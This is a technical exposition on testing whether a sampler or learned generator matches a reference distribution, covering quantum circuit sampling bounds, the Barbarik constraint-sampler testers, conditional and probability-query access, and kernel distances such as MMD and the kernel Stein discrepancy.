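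A reference with a large q₀ can still be hard to test. If we halve every probability in a flat table and give the spare half to a single string, q₀ rises above 1/2 and the simple bound becomes useless. The full bound deletes that string before computing the quasinorm, so the change only halves the quasinorm of the remaining entries.

### Two sizes of circuit

In the experiments, physicists choose the circuit at random. For the usual families of random circuits, the squared probability of a given string averages about 2/4ⁿ, so the squares of all 2ⁿ probabilities add up to about 2/2ⁿ on average. By Markov's inequality, the sum is at most 2/(δ2ⁿ) for all but a fraction δ of circuits. Since q₀² is one of the terms, q₀ is at most √(2/(δ2ⁿ)). Putting this into the simple bound gives the theorem of Hangleiter and colleagues for circuit sampling: for at least a fraction 1 − δ of circuits, no test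 works with fewer than order

(δ2ⁿ)^(1/4) / ε²

samples. For boson sampling, which sends n photons through a network of beam splitters, they obtain order 2ⁿ/ε².

The fourth root makes the circuit bound weak, because the proof allows one string to account for most of the sum of squares. In practice the probabilities are roughly exponentially distributed with mean 1/2ⁿ, and the quasinorm of such a table is about 0.86·√(2ⁿ), nearly that of a uniform table. The figures below use ε = 0.2 (a TV distance of 0.1) and δ = 0.01, and omit constants and truncation.

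| Qubits | Proved lower bound | Estimate for exponentially distributed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 77,000 | 2 billion |
| 70 | 1.5 million | 740 billion |

At 53 qubits, the theorem alone does not rule out a practical test, although the estimated number of samples is large. At 70 qubits, the estimate rises to 740 billion samples, which is impractical on present hardware. Qiu and colleagues report on a 70-qubit experiment on an IBM machine that yielded 1,726 usable samples in 1,950 seconds. At that rate, collecting 740 billion would take about 26,000 years.

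The usual proof that classical computers cannot sample from these circuits relies on the same bound on squared probabilities. It shows that a fast classical sampler could be used to estimate the probabilities of individual strings, which theorists believe is intractable. A sampler with a total error of ε is off by about ε/2ⁿ at a typical string, which is a small relative error only if typical strings have probabilities not far below 1/2ⁿ. Theorists usually prove this condition from the bound on squared probabilities, which also implies that the reference is too flat to test.

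### Flatness without quantum mechanics

How hard a reference is to test depends on how thinly it spreads its probability. Any laptop can sample 70 tosses of a fair coin, but their distribution is at least as hard to test as the quantum device's, because the uniform distribution has the largest quasinorm of any distribution over the same outcomes.

Many learned generators have similarly spread-out references. Suppose a reference model of text never gives any next word a probability above 0.9, which still allows every word to be highly predictable. Any particular 500-word text then has a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, and an identity test on whole texts needs at least on the order of 270 billion sample texts. The same applies to images with some randomness in each pixel, or to a robot's path over hundreds of uncertain steps.

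A concentrated reference takes few samples to test, however long its strings are. If 10,000 strings carry all but ε/16 of the probability, the truncated quasinorm is at most 100, so about 2,500 samples are enough at ε = 0.2, up to a constant factor. But a classical computer can simulate many quantum circuits whose output is this concentrated. Hangleiter and colleagues suggest that references of intermediate flatness might be both hard to simulate and feasible to test.

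### Coarser outcomes

A tester can sort the 2⁷⁰ strings into 1,000 bins and compare only the bin totals with the reference, which takes about 800 samples at ε = 0.2. The certificate then covers only events made up of whole bins. If a fault makes a random half of the strings too likely and the other half too unlikely, the errors almost cancel within each bin and the test will miss them. Hangleiter and colleagues regard such tests as useful for ruling out plausible alternatives, such as a device that outputs uniform noise, but not for certifying a device whose faults could take any form.

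Sometimes only the coarse outcome matters. The quantum part of Shor's factoring algorithm also has an output too spread out to test, but the final result is a pair of factors, which we can check by multiplying them.

### Assumptions about the device

Experimenters usually report a score called the linear cross-entropy, which is 2ⁿ times the average reference probability of the observed strings, minus 1. A perfect device scores about 1 and uniform noise scores 0. The IBM samples scored 0.466, with a standard error of 0.031. If we assume the device outputs a perfect sample with probability 0.466 and uniform noise otherwise, its TV from the reference is about 0.20.

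All of this depends on the assumption. A device that replays a billion recorded strings would also score about 1 and would probably not repeat itself in 1,726 samples, yet its TV from the reference is almost 1. *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018) gives another distribution that has a nearly perfect cross-entropy but is arbitrarily far from the ideal distribution. The logarithmic version of the score bounds the TV if the device's entropy is at least as high as the reference's, a condition the replaying device fails. But estimating the entropy of an unknown distribution takes almost k samples. Computing the score is also slow, because the tester needs the reference probability of every observed string. *A Cryptographic Perspective on the Verifiability of Quantum Advantage* (2023) describes the method as efficient in samples but not in computation.

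A weaker assumption is that some efficient program generates the samples. Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States*, prove that the number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with n, even if the program makes the samples depend on one another. Their test for classical programs builds on an idea of Scott Aaronson's. A string with reference probability 2⁻ᵇ should take about b bits to describe, and samples from the reference can almost never be described in far fewer. If the samples come from a short program with a different distribution, they can be described in fewer bits, because the program helps to describe them. Paninski's √k lower bound doesn't apply here because the fault it uses requires a separate coin toss for every pair of outcomes, and no short program can store 2⁶⁹ coin tosses. For a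 trained network, the program would include the weights, so the number of samples would have to grow with the size of the network.

However, Cavalar and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient test of this kind works for any classically samplable reference with high entropy. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography relies on them. A faulty device could replace its random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which would move its distribution far from the reference in a way no efficient test could detect.

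### Help from the device or its supplier

The tester can also exchange messages with the device instead of only collecting samples. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (2026) proves that this interaction lets a classical tester verify samples from any distribution that a quantum computer can generate efficiently. The guarantee holds only against devices with limited computing power, and it assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard even for quantum computers.

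Access to a sampler's internal probabilities makes testing much easier. Qiu and colleagues wrote a classical program that imitates a 64-qubit IBM experiment. It draws the first 44 bits uniformly, then calculates the probabilities of all 2²⁰ possible endings and draws one. For 64 of its 1,389 samples, they recalculated those probabilities at higher precision and measured how far the program's own values exceeded the ideal ones. The average excess equals the TV exactly, so these 64 checks bounded the TV at 0.048 with nominal 95 per cent confidence, though the researchers chose this analysis after the run. If the 64 checks had found no excess at all, the bound would still have been about 0.046.

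The device's supplier might be able to help with testing, even if the device itself cannot. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) reviews proof systems in which a prover who knows the whole distribution, but may lie, tries to convince a tester who has only samples. Herman and Rothblum designed a two-message protocol that verifies a prover's claim about a distribution's distance from uniform with only about √k samples, whereas a tester without help needs almost k. With this protocol, a tolerant certificate for the scenario generator would need roughly as many samples as detecting a mismatch. For 70 qubits, however, √k is still about 34 billion.

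Proving a mismatch is much easier, and in some settings takes a constant number of samples. Suppose the tester secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the device or a uniformly random string, then asks which it was. If the two distributions are the same, no prover can be right more than half the time on average. If their TV is 0.2, a prover who knows both can be right 60 per cent of the time, and a few hundred rounds will reveal this whatever the value of k. A developer who wants a certificate of closeness has to prove the opposite claim, and this method does not work for that.

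### Closeness as judged by limited distinguishers

TV counts every possible event, including events that no realistic procedure could ever check. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, restrict the comparison to a chosen class F of yes-or-no functions of the output, called distinguishers. The fooling distance between two distributions P and R is the largest gap that any of them finds:

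dist_F(P, R) = max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − R(f = 1)|

(For infinite classes the maximum becomes a supremum.) If F contains every function, this distance is the TV. In one of their examples, the outputs are lists of patients' medical features and F contains all decision trees of a certain size, so the distance is large only if some simple rule picks out a group of patients that is over- or under-represented.

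If F has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough, however many outcomes there are. The tester estimates the probability that each distinguisher outputs yes and compares it with the reference value. For example, if 10,000 bits can specify any distinguisher in F, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, and about 1.4 million samples are enough to estimate all their probabilities to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the outputs are 70-bit strings or images. Because the tester estimates the distance itself, tolerance requires few extra samples. If the largest observed gap is 0.02, the tester can certify a fooling distance of at most 0.07.

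Bun and colleagues also give a bound for each reference, using Rademacher complexity. Suppose m samples are drawn from the reference and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The Rademacher complexity is the average correlation between these labels and the answers of the distinguisher that best matches them. If it is at most ε/16, about m samples plus a term of order 1/ε² are enough for an identity test. If it is above 4ε, the test needs at least order √m samples. The proof of the lower bound uses another replaying device, which prints only about half of a recorded list of m strings. Some distinguisher in F can recognise that half, but the tester cannot identify it until strings start to repeat.

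A test that needs few samples can still be slow, because the tester may have to search all of F. It can search by training a classifier to separate the component's samples from the reference's. With equal numbers of each, the lowest error rate any distinguisher in F can achieve is ½ − ½·dist_F, so a fooling distance of 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of 0.45. A classifier's failure to get below 0.45 is evidence of closeness only if the training method provably comes near the lowest error rate in F. Such methods exist for some cases, including small decision trees when the reference is uniform.

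This approach can't support claims of quantum advantage, because two different distributions can have a fooling distance of zero. Hangleiter and colleagues cite an observation by Brandão that, for most boson-sampling devices and any fixed size of distinguisher, a somewhat larger classical circuit can produce outputs that no distinguisher of that size can distinguish from the device's. The approach suits a verified system better, because the system's proof is about particular failures. Everything between the component's output and the failure acts as a single distinguisher. If that distinguisher belongs to F, the additive bound on failures still holds, with the fooling distance in place of the TV distance.

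## A constraint sampler: fewer samples when the tester has more access

Suppose the scenario generator describes each scenario with a hundred yes-or-no variables, and a logical formula rules out impossible combinations, such as snow on a hot day. Every combination that satisfies the formula is a solution, with a weight that determines how often it should appear. A constraint sampler is a program that draws solutions with probability proportional to their weights. Exact samplers exist but are slow, so engineers often prefer fast heuristic programs with no proof that they sample correctly. Here the exact sampler is the reference model and the fast program is the component. The fast programs in this section are hand-written, but a tester would face the same problem with a learned one.

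Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020) note in *On Testing of Samplers* that such formulas often have far more than 2⁷⁰ solutions, so a test based on plain samples would be as impractical as it was for the 70-qubit processor. However, the tester can also change the formula, which makes a different kind of test possible.

### Comparing two solutions at a time

In conditional sampling, the tester chooses a set of outcomes and receives a sample from the component's distribution restricted to that set. If the set is a pair, x and y, the component returns x with probability p(x)/(p(x) + p(y)), however small both probabilities are. Paninski's lower bound no longer applies because it relies on a fault hidden within pairs of outcomes, which the tester can now compare directly.

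The earlier generator makes half of its scenarios 20 per cent more likely than the reference does, and the other half 20 per cent less likely. In each round, the tester draws one scenario from the generator and one from the reference. The first comes from the overproduced half with probability 0.6 and the second from the underproduced half with probability 0.5, so both happen in three rounds out of ten. When restricted to such a pair, the generator returns the first scenario 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. If the tester makes 1,000 restricted draws per round and raises an alarm when the first scenario exceeds 55 per cent of them, ten rounds catch the fault about 97 per cent of the time, whether there are a million scenarios or 2⁷⁰.

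Chakraborty and Meel built the first practical tester of this kind, Barbarik, in 2019. It tests samplers that are supposed to be uniform and needs on the order of 1/(ε₂ − 2ε₁)⁴ samples, regardless of the number of solutions. Barbarik must reject any sampler at an l1 distance of ε₂ or more from uniform, but it is only required to accept samplers that give every solution a probability within a factor of 1 ± ε₁ of the correct one. This strict definition of "close" helps keep the number of samples low, and it matches the guarantee some samplers already offer.

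Barbarik2, the tester that Meel and colleagues introduced, handles any weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one solution from the component and one from the exact sampler.
2. Use the ratio of their weights to calculate how often an exact sampler restricted to these two would return the first.
3. Rewrite the formula so that it allows only these two.
4. Run the component on the new formula and count how often it returns the first.

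Barbarik2 rejects the component if the count is too high in any round. In the paper's experiments, ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₂ is 1.6 (a TV distance of 0.8). When the two solutions have equal weight, an acceptable sampler returns the first one at most 55 per cent of the time. For a sampler at the rejection distance, at least one round in five produces a pair where it returns the first solution at least 61 per cent of the time. Barbarik2 sets its rejection threshold halfway between these two rates and draws about 6,200 samples per round, or about 86,000 over its 14 rounds.

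Unequal weights make the comparison harder. If one solution has 1,000 times the weight of the other, an exact sampler returns the lighter one about once in 1,000 draws, and the tester needs many thousands of draws to check that rate. The tilt of a formula is the largest ratio between the weights of any two solutions, and Barbarik2's worst-case bound is of order

tilt² / (ε₂(ε₂ − 6ε₁)³).

For one formula with a tilt of 4 × 10¹¹, the bound is 6 × 10²⁷ samples. In practice the test uses far fewer, because it rarely draws extreme pairs and it stops at the first bad pair. On that formula, it rejected two samplers after 14,012 and 4,627 samples.

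### Which samplers passed

Meel and colleagues tested three samplers on 72 formulas, allowing a 20 per cent chance of error in each verdict.

| Sampler | Proof of closeness? | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | Yes | 35 | 0 | 37 |
| wSTS | No | 7 | 62 | 3 |
| wQuicksampler | No | 4 | 68 | 0 |

wUniGen has no verdict on 37 formulas because it could not sample from them, which shows why engineers turn to the faster programs. The results fit what theory predicts for wUniGen, but a pass says little about the other two. A sampler with a TV of 0.7 from the reference is allowed to pass. A rejection is more informative because it comes with a witness: a restricted formula on which anyone can rerun the sampler and see the wrong frequencies.

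*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) removes the dependence on tilt. Its tester, Barbarik3, reads the reference probability of every solution it draws and sorts the solutions into buckets, so that reference probabilities within a bucket differ by at most a factor of two. It checks that the component and the reference land in each bucket about equally often, then compares pairs only within buckets. For n variables there are slightly more than n buckets, so the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to n. The best known lower bound is about √n. Barbarik3 reached a verdict on wSTS for all 87 formulas taken from practical problems, while Barbarik2 did so for only 16 within the limits of 100 million samples and 16 hours.

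On one formula with seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted wSTS after 24 million samples, and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. Both verdicts may be correct, because the experiment set the rejection distance at a TV of 0.9, and a tester may give either answer for most samplers below that distance. The formula has at most 128 solutions, so 24 million plain samples would have measured the TV to within about 0.002.

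### The assumption behind a pass

A formula with only two solutions would differ greatly from the original, and a sampler might behave differently on it. Barbarik2 therefore adds 12 new variables and a constraint on them that has 4,095 solutions. The new formula has 8,190 solutions, 4,095 for each member of the pair. The constraint is a chain formula, whose "ands" and "ors" follow the binary digits of its number of solutions. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, and the formula a₁ or (a₂ and (a₃ or a₄)) has 11 solutions.

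The tester still observes the sampler on the restricted formula but needs to learn about its behavior on the original one. Meel and colleagues call a sampler "subquery consistent" if its outputs on the restricted formula are independent samples from its original distribution, conditional on the two chosen solutions.

Barbarik2 accepts good samplers even without this assumption, because a good sampler is, by the paper's definition, close to the exact one on every formula, including the restricted one. It needs the assumption to reject bad samplers, since it can be relied on to catch a bad sampler only if the sampler's faults also appear on the restricted formula. Without the assumption, passing the test does not guarantee that a sampler is close to the exact one.

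A sampler can break the assumption even if it wasn't designed to fool the test. Suppose a sampler lists all the solutions when there are fewer than 10,000 and picks one with exactly the right probability, but uses a crude heuristic when there are more. Every restricted formula has 8,190 solutions, so the sampler would use its exact method on all of them, and Barbarik2 would almost certainly accept it, however bad the heuristic is.

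Meel and colleagues write that nobody knows how to test whether a sampler is subquery consistent. They cite their test's many rejections as evidence that ordinary samplers are consistent, and call this evidence weak in one passage and strong in another. It seems weak, because the inconsistent samplers that matter are the bad ones that pass the test. The 11 passes of wSTS and wQuicksampler might come from accurate sampling, distances below the rejection threshold, or inconsistency, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

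The assumption would be even less safe for a neural scenario generator. It has no formula to edit, so the tester might add an instruction to produce either scenario A or scenario B. A network that produces A three times as often as B on its usual input may not keep that ratio when the input names both. It might produce each equally often, or favour whichever is named first. The tester would then be measuring how the network responds to named options, not the distribution that the verification argument relies on. The altered input could cause a false alarm or hide a fault that appears only on ordinary inputs. A developer could also train the network to do well on such paired instructions without improving its ordinary output.

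The tester can avoid the assumption by leaving the input unchanged and discarding every output except A and B. This is genuine conditional sampling, but if a million scenarios were equally likely, only about one draw in 500,000 would be usable.

### Fixing the output one bit at a time

Some components can be restricted without an artificial input because they build each output in stages. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) calls a sampler self-reducible if fixing the first few bits of the output gives another valid input to the same sampler, which then draws the remaining bits with their original conditional probabilities. Self-reducibility is still an assumption, but it is easier to justify than consistency on arbitrary pairs, because a neural generator that writes its output piece by piece already chooses each piece given the earlier ones.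 If the tester can supply the opening of an output exactly as the network would have written it, the network continues as it would in an ordinary run.

The tester draws a solution x and estimates p(x), its probability under the component. It measures how often the first bit matches x, then fixes that bit and measures how often the second matches, and so on. The product of the n frequencies is the estimate of p(x). The reference model gives q(x), its own probability for x, and the tester uses both values to estimate the TV distance with a formula derived below.

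Order n²/γ² samples are enough to estimate p(x) with a relative error of γ. The errors in different bits partly cancel, so each frequency only has to be estimated to within γ/√n. Without that cancellation, each would have to be estimated to within γ/n, which would take order n³/γ² samples in total. The tester repeats this for about 1/ε² solutions, with γ proportional to ε, so estimating the TV distance to within ε takes order n²/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for tolerant testing with this kind of access is of order n/log n, so the method may use about n times more samples than necessary.

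Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried the method on samplers that put items in a random order subject to rules such as "a comes before b". Each bit records the order of one pair of items. Across 90 sets of rules, a sampler built on STS had the smallest estimated distance from uniform in 69, and one built on QuickSampler had the largest in 48. These rankings are uncertain because the guaranteed error of each estimate was 0.3. On the largest problem in the paper's main table, with n = 41, the three estimated distances were 0.33, 0.15 and 0.15.

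Each of those estimates took about 47 million samples. The problem's ten items have at most 3.6 million possible orders, so learning the whole distribution from the same number of plain samples would have given an error of about 0.14. The bit-by-bit method's advantage appears on larger problems, because n² grows much more slowly than the number of possible orders.

### When the reference is also unknown

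All these testers require known reference weights or probabilities. If the reference is also a black box, the tester needs a two-sample test. With conditional sampling, the number of samples can be independent of k for an identity test but not for a two-sample test, as Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018) prove in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries*.

Their proof confines both distributions to a small subset of the outcomes, whose size the tester doesn't know. If the tester conditions on too small a set, it misses that subset entirely, and if the set is too large, almost every draw is a new outcome, which reveals very little. Comparing pairs of outcomes it has already seen doesn't help much either, because the distributions divide their probability among groups of outcomes whose sizes grow exponentially. Outcomes in the same group are equally likely,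 so comparing two of them shows no difference between the distributions. When the two come from different groups, one is usually so much more likely that both distributions return it almost every time. A tester with a reference table could look up which sets of outcomes to compare.

An adaptive tester, which chooses each set after seeing earlier results, can start with a rough guess at the right size and refine it, so the number of samples it needs depends on log log k. A non-adaptive tester must choose all its sets in advance, for example because it has to submit a complete test plan, so it has to cover about log k possible sizes.

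*Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, October 2026) settled the non-adaptive two-sample case, up to smaller logarithmic factors. The algorithm picks random sets of many different densities, samples both distributions within each set, and looks for an outcome whose two frequencies differ by a large enough proportion. The table gives the best upper bounds, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

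| Access | Reference known | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Plain samples | √k/ε² | √k/ε² or k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), whichever is larger |
| Conditional, sets fixed in advance | log k/ε² | log k/ε² |
| Conditional, sets chosen along the way | 1/ε² | (log log k)/ε + 1/ε⁵ |

For k = 2⁷⁰, log₂ k is 70 and log₂ log₂ k is about 6. The previous non-adaptive bound for two unknown distributions grew as log¹²k, which for this k exceeds the number of outcomes. Kamath's result also means that not knowing the reference hardly matters for a tester who must plan every set in advance.

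Barbarik draws two solutions and then conditions on them, which needs one round of adaptivity. Kamath points out that one round is enough to reach the 1/ε² rate for identity testing.

Conditional samples also reduce the number of samples needed for tolerant testing. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025) gives an algorithm that estimates the TV distance between two unknown distributions from order (log log k)/ε² + 1/ε⁷ samples, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε. The number of outcomes, k, has little effect on this total, but at ε = 0.1 the second term alone is ten million. These bounds also exclude the work of describing each set to the component. Nobody could list a random half of 2⁷⁰ solutions, which is one reason practical testers use pairs or fix individual bits.

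### Reading the probabilities directly

*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) shows that if the tester can read the probability of any outcome as well as draw samples, the number of samples it needs no longer depends on the number of outcomes.

Let p be the component's distribution and q the reference. Since increases and decreases in probability balance, the TV is the sum of p(x) − q(x) over the outcomes where p is larger. Taking out a factor of p(x) gives

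TV(p, q) = Σ p(x) · max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)).

This is the average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)) over samples from the component. For the road sensor on thin ice at dusk, a sample labelled "icy" scores 0, because the network produces that label less often than the table does. "Wet" scores 1 − 0.20/0.21, or about 0.048, and "dry" scores 1 − 0.10/0.15, or about 0.333. Weighted by the network's probabilities, these scores average 0.06, the TV calculated earlier.

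Every score lies between 0 and 1, so the chance that the average of N scores is off by more than γ is at most 2e^(−2Nγ²). For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, about 18,400 samples are enough, whether there are three outcomes or 2⁷⁰. The scenario generator, which has a million outcomes, would need around 700 million plain samples, ignoring constant factors.

The method is tolerant, and Canonne and Rubinfeld prove that no tolerant test with this access can use fewer than order 1/ε² samples. Detecting a mismatch takes only order 1/ε samples. If the TV is at least 0.01, each sample has at least a 1 per cent chance of falling on an outcome where p(x) is larger than q(x), so 299 samples will reveal a difference with 95 per cent confidence. However, that test would also reject a component because of a harmless rounding error.

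The formula requires both sets of probabilities to be normalised, so that each set sums to 1. Suppose the component matches the reference exactly but reports probabilities twice as large as they should be. Every sample then scores 0.5, and the estimated TV is 0.5 instead of 0. Reporting half the true values is more dangerous, because it hides any fault that makes outcomes up to twice as likely as they should be. For a constraint sampler, normalising means adding up the weights of all the solutions, which is a hard problem. Barbarik2 avoids this sum by using only ratios of weights. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran an exact solution counter to obtain their reference probabilities.

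Small errors in the reported values add a bounded error to the distance estimate. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) considers reported values that are within a factor of 1 ± γ of some distribution whose TV distance from the true one is at most β. If this holds for both the component and the reference, the estimate can be off by a further 2γ/(1 − γ) + 3β. When γ and β are both 0.01, this additional error is about 0.05, which is as large as the whole margin for the road sensor.

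The reported probabilities must also be the ones with which the component actually draws its outputs. A component could be designed to return the reference's q(x) whenever the tester asks for p(x), and its estimated TV would then be 0 whatever it produced. The reported probabilities can also be wrong unintentionally, for example if a filter removes some outputs after the network has calculated their probabilities. Checking the reported distribution with plain samples would be another identity test, which is impractical when k is very large. The tester can avoid that check by running the network, reading the probabilities it calculates and drawing outputs from them directly, provided the deployed system draws its outputs the same way.

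## A generator with continuous outputs: kernel distances

Suppose the driving simulation also needs position errors for the car's satellite receiver. A learned generator produces each error as a real number, which is how many metres too far left or right the receiver places the car. The reference model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. This example uses a single number to keep the arithmetic short. Most generators produce vectors with many coordinates, and the formulas for them have the same form.

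Counting repeats no longer works, because two draws from a normal distribution never match exactly. Sorting the outputs into bins is impractical when they have many coordinates, because ten bins per coordinate make 10²⁰ bins for a vector with 20 coordinates.

TV is also a poor distance here. Computers store numbers to a fixed number of digits, and the normal distribution gives the set of all such numbers probability 0, so every generator that runs on a computer has a TV of 1 from the reference. Even without rounding, a generator that replays L recorded errors has a TV of 1, and a tester needs around √L samples to see a repeat. Since L can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of samples can rule out such a generator unless the tester assumes something about the component. Kernel distances avoid this problem by comparing the averages of smooth functions instead of the probabilities of all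 events.

### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel κ(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

κ(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical outputs, 0.61 for outputs σ apart and 0.01 for outputs 3σ apart, where σ is a width the tester chooses. Kernels also exist for text and other non-numeric outputs.

The mean embedding of a distribution p is the function μₚ(t), the average of κ(X, t) when X is drawn from p. The tester estimates it by centering a bump of width σ on each sampled output and averaging the bumps.

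The kernel also determines a class of functions, consisting of weighted sums of bumps, f(t) = Σ aᵢκ(xᵢ, t), and their limits. The size, or norm, of such a sum is given by ‖f‖² = ΣΣ aᵢaⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is never negative for a valid kernel. A single Gaussian bump has norm 1, and tall or jagged functions have large norms. Under the matching inner product, the inner product of f with the bump at x is f(x). Averaging over x drawn from p shows that the inner product of f with μₚ is the average of f under p. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses this property to define the mean embedding.

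The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a component p and a reference q is the largest difference between the averages of f under p and under q, over all f in the class with norm at most 1. That difference is the inner product of f with μₚ − μ_q, which is largest when f points in the same direction as μₚ − μ_q. The MMD is therefore ‖μₚ − μ_q‖, and multiplying out the square gives

MMD² = E κ(X, X′) + E κ(Y, Y′) − 2 E κ(X, Y),

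where E denotes an average, X and X′ are independent outputs of the component, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the reference. TV comes from the same construction with a larger class of functions, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains.

The tester estimates the MMD by replacing each average with an average over pairs of samples. Suppose the component produces 0 and 1, the reference simulator produces 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The four ordered pairs of component outputs, counting each output paired with itself, have similarities 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. The reference pairs also average 0.803. The mixed pairs have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate of MMD² is 0.803 + 0.803 − 0.444 = 1.162, so the estimated MMD is 1.08.

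Even two samples from the same distribution give a positive estimate, so the tester needs a threshold. If the component and reference are identical, every way of dividing the four numbers into two pairs is equally likely. Dividing them into {0, 3} and {1, 2} gives an MMD of 0.75, and {0, 2} and {1, 3} gives 0.47. The observed value is larger than both, but this happens one time in three by chance. With four outputs a side there are 35 divisions, so the observed value has only a 1/35 chance of being the largest, which would be significant at the 5 per cent level. For larger samples, the tester shuffles the labels at random a few hundred times and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting estimates as the threshold. This permutation test has the right level at any sample size, but it only tests whether the two distributions are equal. To certify that the distance is within a margin, the tester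 needs to know how the estimate is distributed when the true distance equals that margin, and shuffling doesn't show this.

### Why the number of coordinates drops out

The mean embedding of a sample is an average of N independent bumps. Its expected squared distance from the true mean embedding is

(E κ(X, X) − E κ(X, X′)) / N,

which is at most K/N if κ(x, x) never exceeds K. The number of coordinates does not appear. For a Gaussian kernel, K = 1, so with 10,000 samples from each side the estimated MMD is off by at most 0.02 on average.

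TV has no such guarantee, because it includes the event "the output is one of the N numbers just observed", which has frequency 1 in the sample and probability 0 under a continuous distribution. This event has little effect on the MMD. A function that equals about 1 at N widely separated points and about 0 elsewhere is a sum of N bumps with norm about √N, so scaling it to norm 1 reduces its height to about 1/√N.

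However, the same fault can have a much smaller MMD in high dimensions. Suppose the reference has d independent standard normal coordinates and the component shifts one of them by 1. The TV is 0.38 for any d. If the tester sets σ to √(2d), the typical distance between two outputs, the MMD is 0.41 for d = 1 but only 0.055 for d = 100. Given enough samples, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 would certify the component with d = 100 but not the one with d = 1.

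### A small MMD can hide a large TV

Any function f with norm at most 1 lies between −√K and √K, because f(x) is the inner product of f with a bump whose norm is at most √K. The averages of f under p and q therefore differ by at most √K times the total absolute difference between the densities, which is twice the TV. This gives

MMD ≤ 2√K · TV.

A large MMD therefore proves a large TV. The bound says nothing in the other direction, as Schölpple and Steinwart (2023) point out in *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?*

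Suppose the generator's density is the reference density multiplied by 1 + cos(2πx), where x is the error in metres. The generator then produces errors near whole numbers of metres almost twice as often as the reference does, and almost never produces errors halfway between whole numbers. The table compares this ripple with two other faults.

| Fault | TV | MMD, σ = 1 m | MMD, σ = 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
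| Every error shifted by 1 m | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Ripple with a wavelength of 1 m | 0.32 | 0.0007 | 0.17 |
| Every error rounded to the nearest millimetre | 1 | below 0.0005 | below 0.005 |

With the wider kernel, a tester would need millions of samples to detect the ripple. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) shows that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, the MMD is proportional to the square root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities after both are blurred by the same random noise. When σ is 1 metre, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres, enough to blur away a one-metre ripple. Halving the ripple's wavelength reduces the MMD to about 2 × 10⁻¹².

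Some kernels miss faults completely. With κ(x, y) = xy, the MMD is just the difference in means, and with (1 + xy)² it depends only on the mean and variance. A kernel is called characteristic if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the ripple shows that a test using it can still have little chance of detecting a difference at realistic sample sizes.

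Testers often set σ to the median distance between samples. For a certificate, it makes more sense to base σ on the size of error that matters to the system, because changing σ changes the meaning of any margin.

### What a bound on the MMD guarantees

If the MMD is at most θ, the averages of any function f in the kernel's class under the component and the reference differ by at most θ‖f‖. Suppose an error between 2.5 and 3.5 metres to the left puts the car in the wrong lane. The function that equals 1 in this range and 0 elsewhere has jumps, so it is not in the Gaussian kernel's class. The tester can bound it from above with a Gaussian bump of width 1 metre, centred at 3 metres and scaled to height 1.13 so that it is at least 1 throughout the range. The bump has norm 1.13 and its average under the reference is 0.084. If the MMD is at most 0.02, the component therefore makes a wrong-lane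 error with probability at most 0.084 + 1.13 × 0.02, or 0.107.

The reference probability of a wrong-lane error is only 0.006. Most of the gap arises because the bump spreads well beyond the dangerous range. Other functions in the class fit the range more closely, but their larger norms multiply θ. The MMD is better suited to a proof that uses the average of a smooth quantity, such as the expected braking distance, if that quantity belongs to the class.

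Schölpple and Steinwart show that in one dimension, for some kernels, a small MMD bounds how much the average of any Lipschitz function, whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, can differ between the two distributions. In three or more dimensions, no bounded kernel has a class that contains all bounded Lipschitz functions on a cube, so this approach cannot provide the guarantee. The smoothness that a function needs to be covered grows in proportion to the dimension.

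### A density without its constant

Some reference models are densities that are easy to evaluate up to a constant factor but slow to sample from. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) gives the example of a restricted Boltzmann machine, which uses hidden binary variables to score a vector of 50 numbers. Drawing a reference sample took 58 seconds on average, and the samples were not fully independent. The kernel test, which needed no reference samples, took 0.84 seconds.

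The test uses the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), which depends on the reference only through its score function, s(x), the slope of log q(x). If q(x) = g(x)/Z, where Z is an unknown constant, then log q(x) = log g(x) − log Z, and the log Z term disappears when we take the slope. For the standard normal reference, s(x) = −x.

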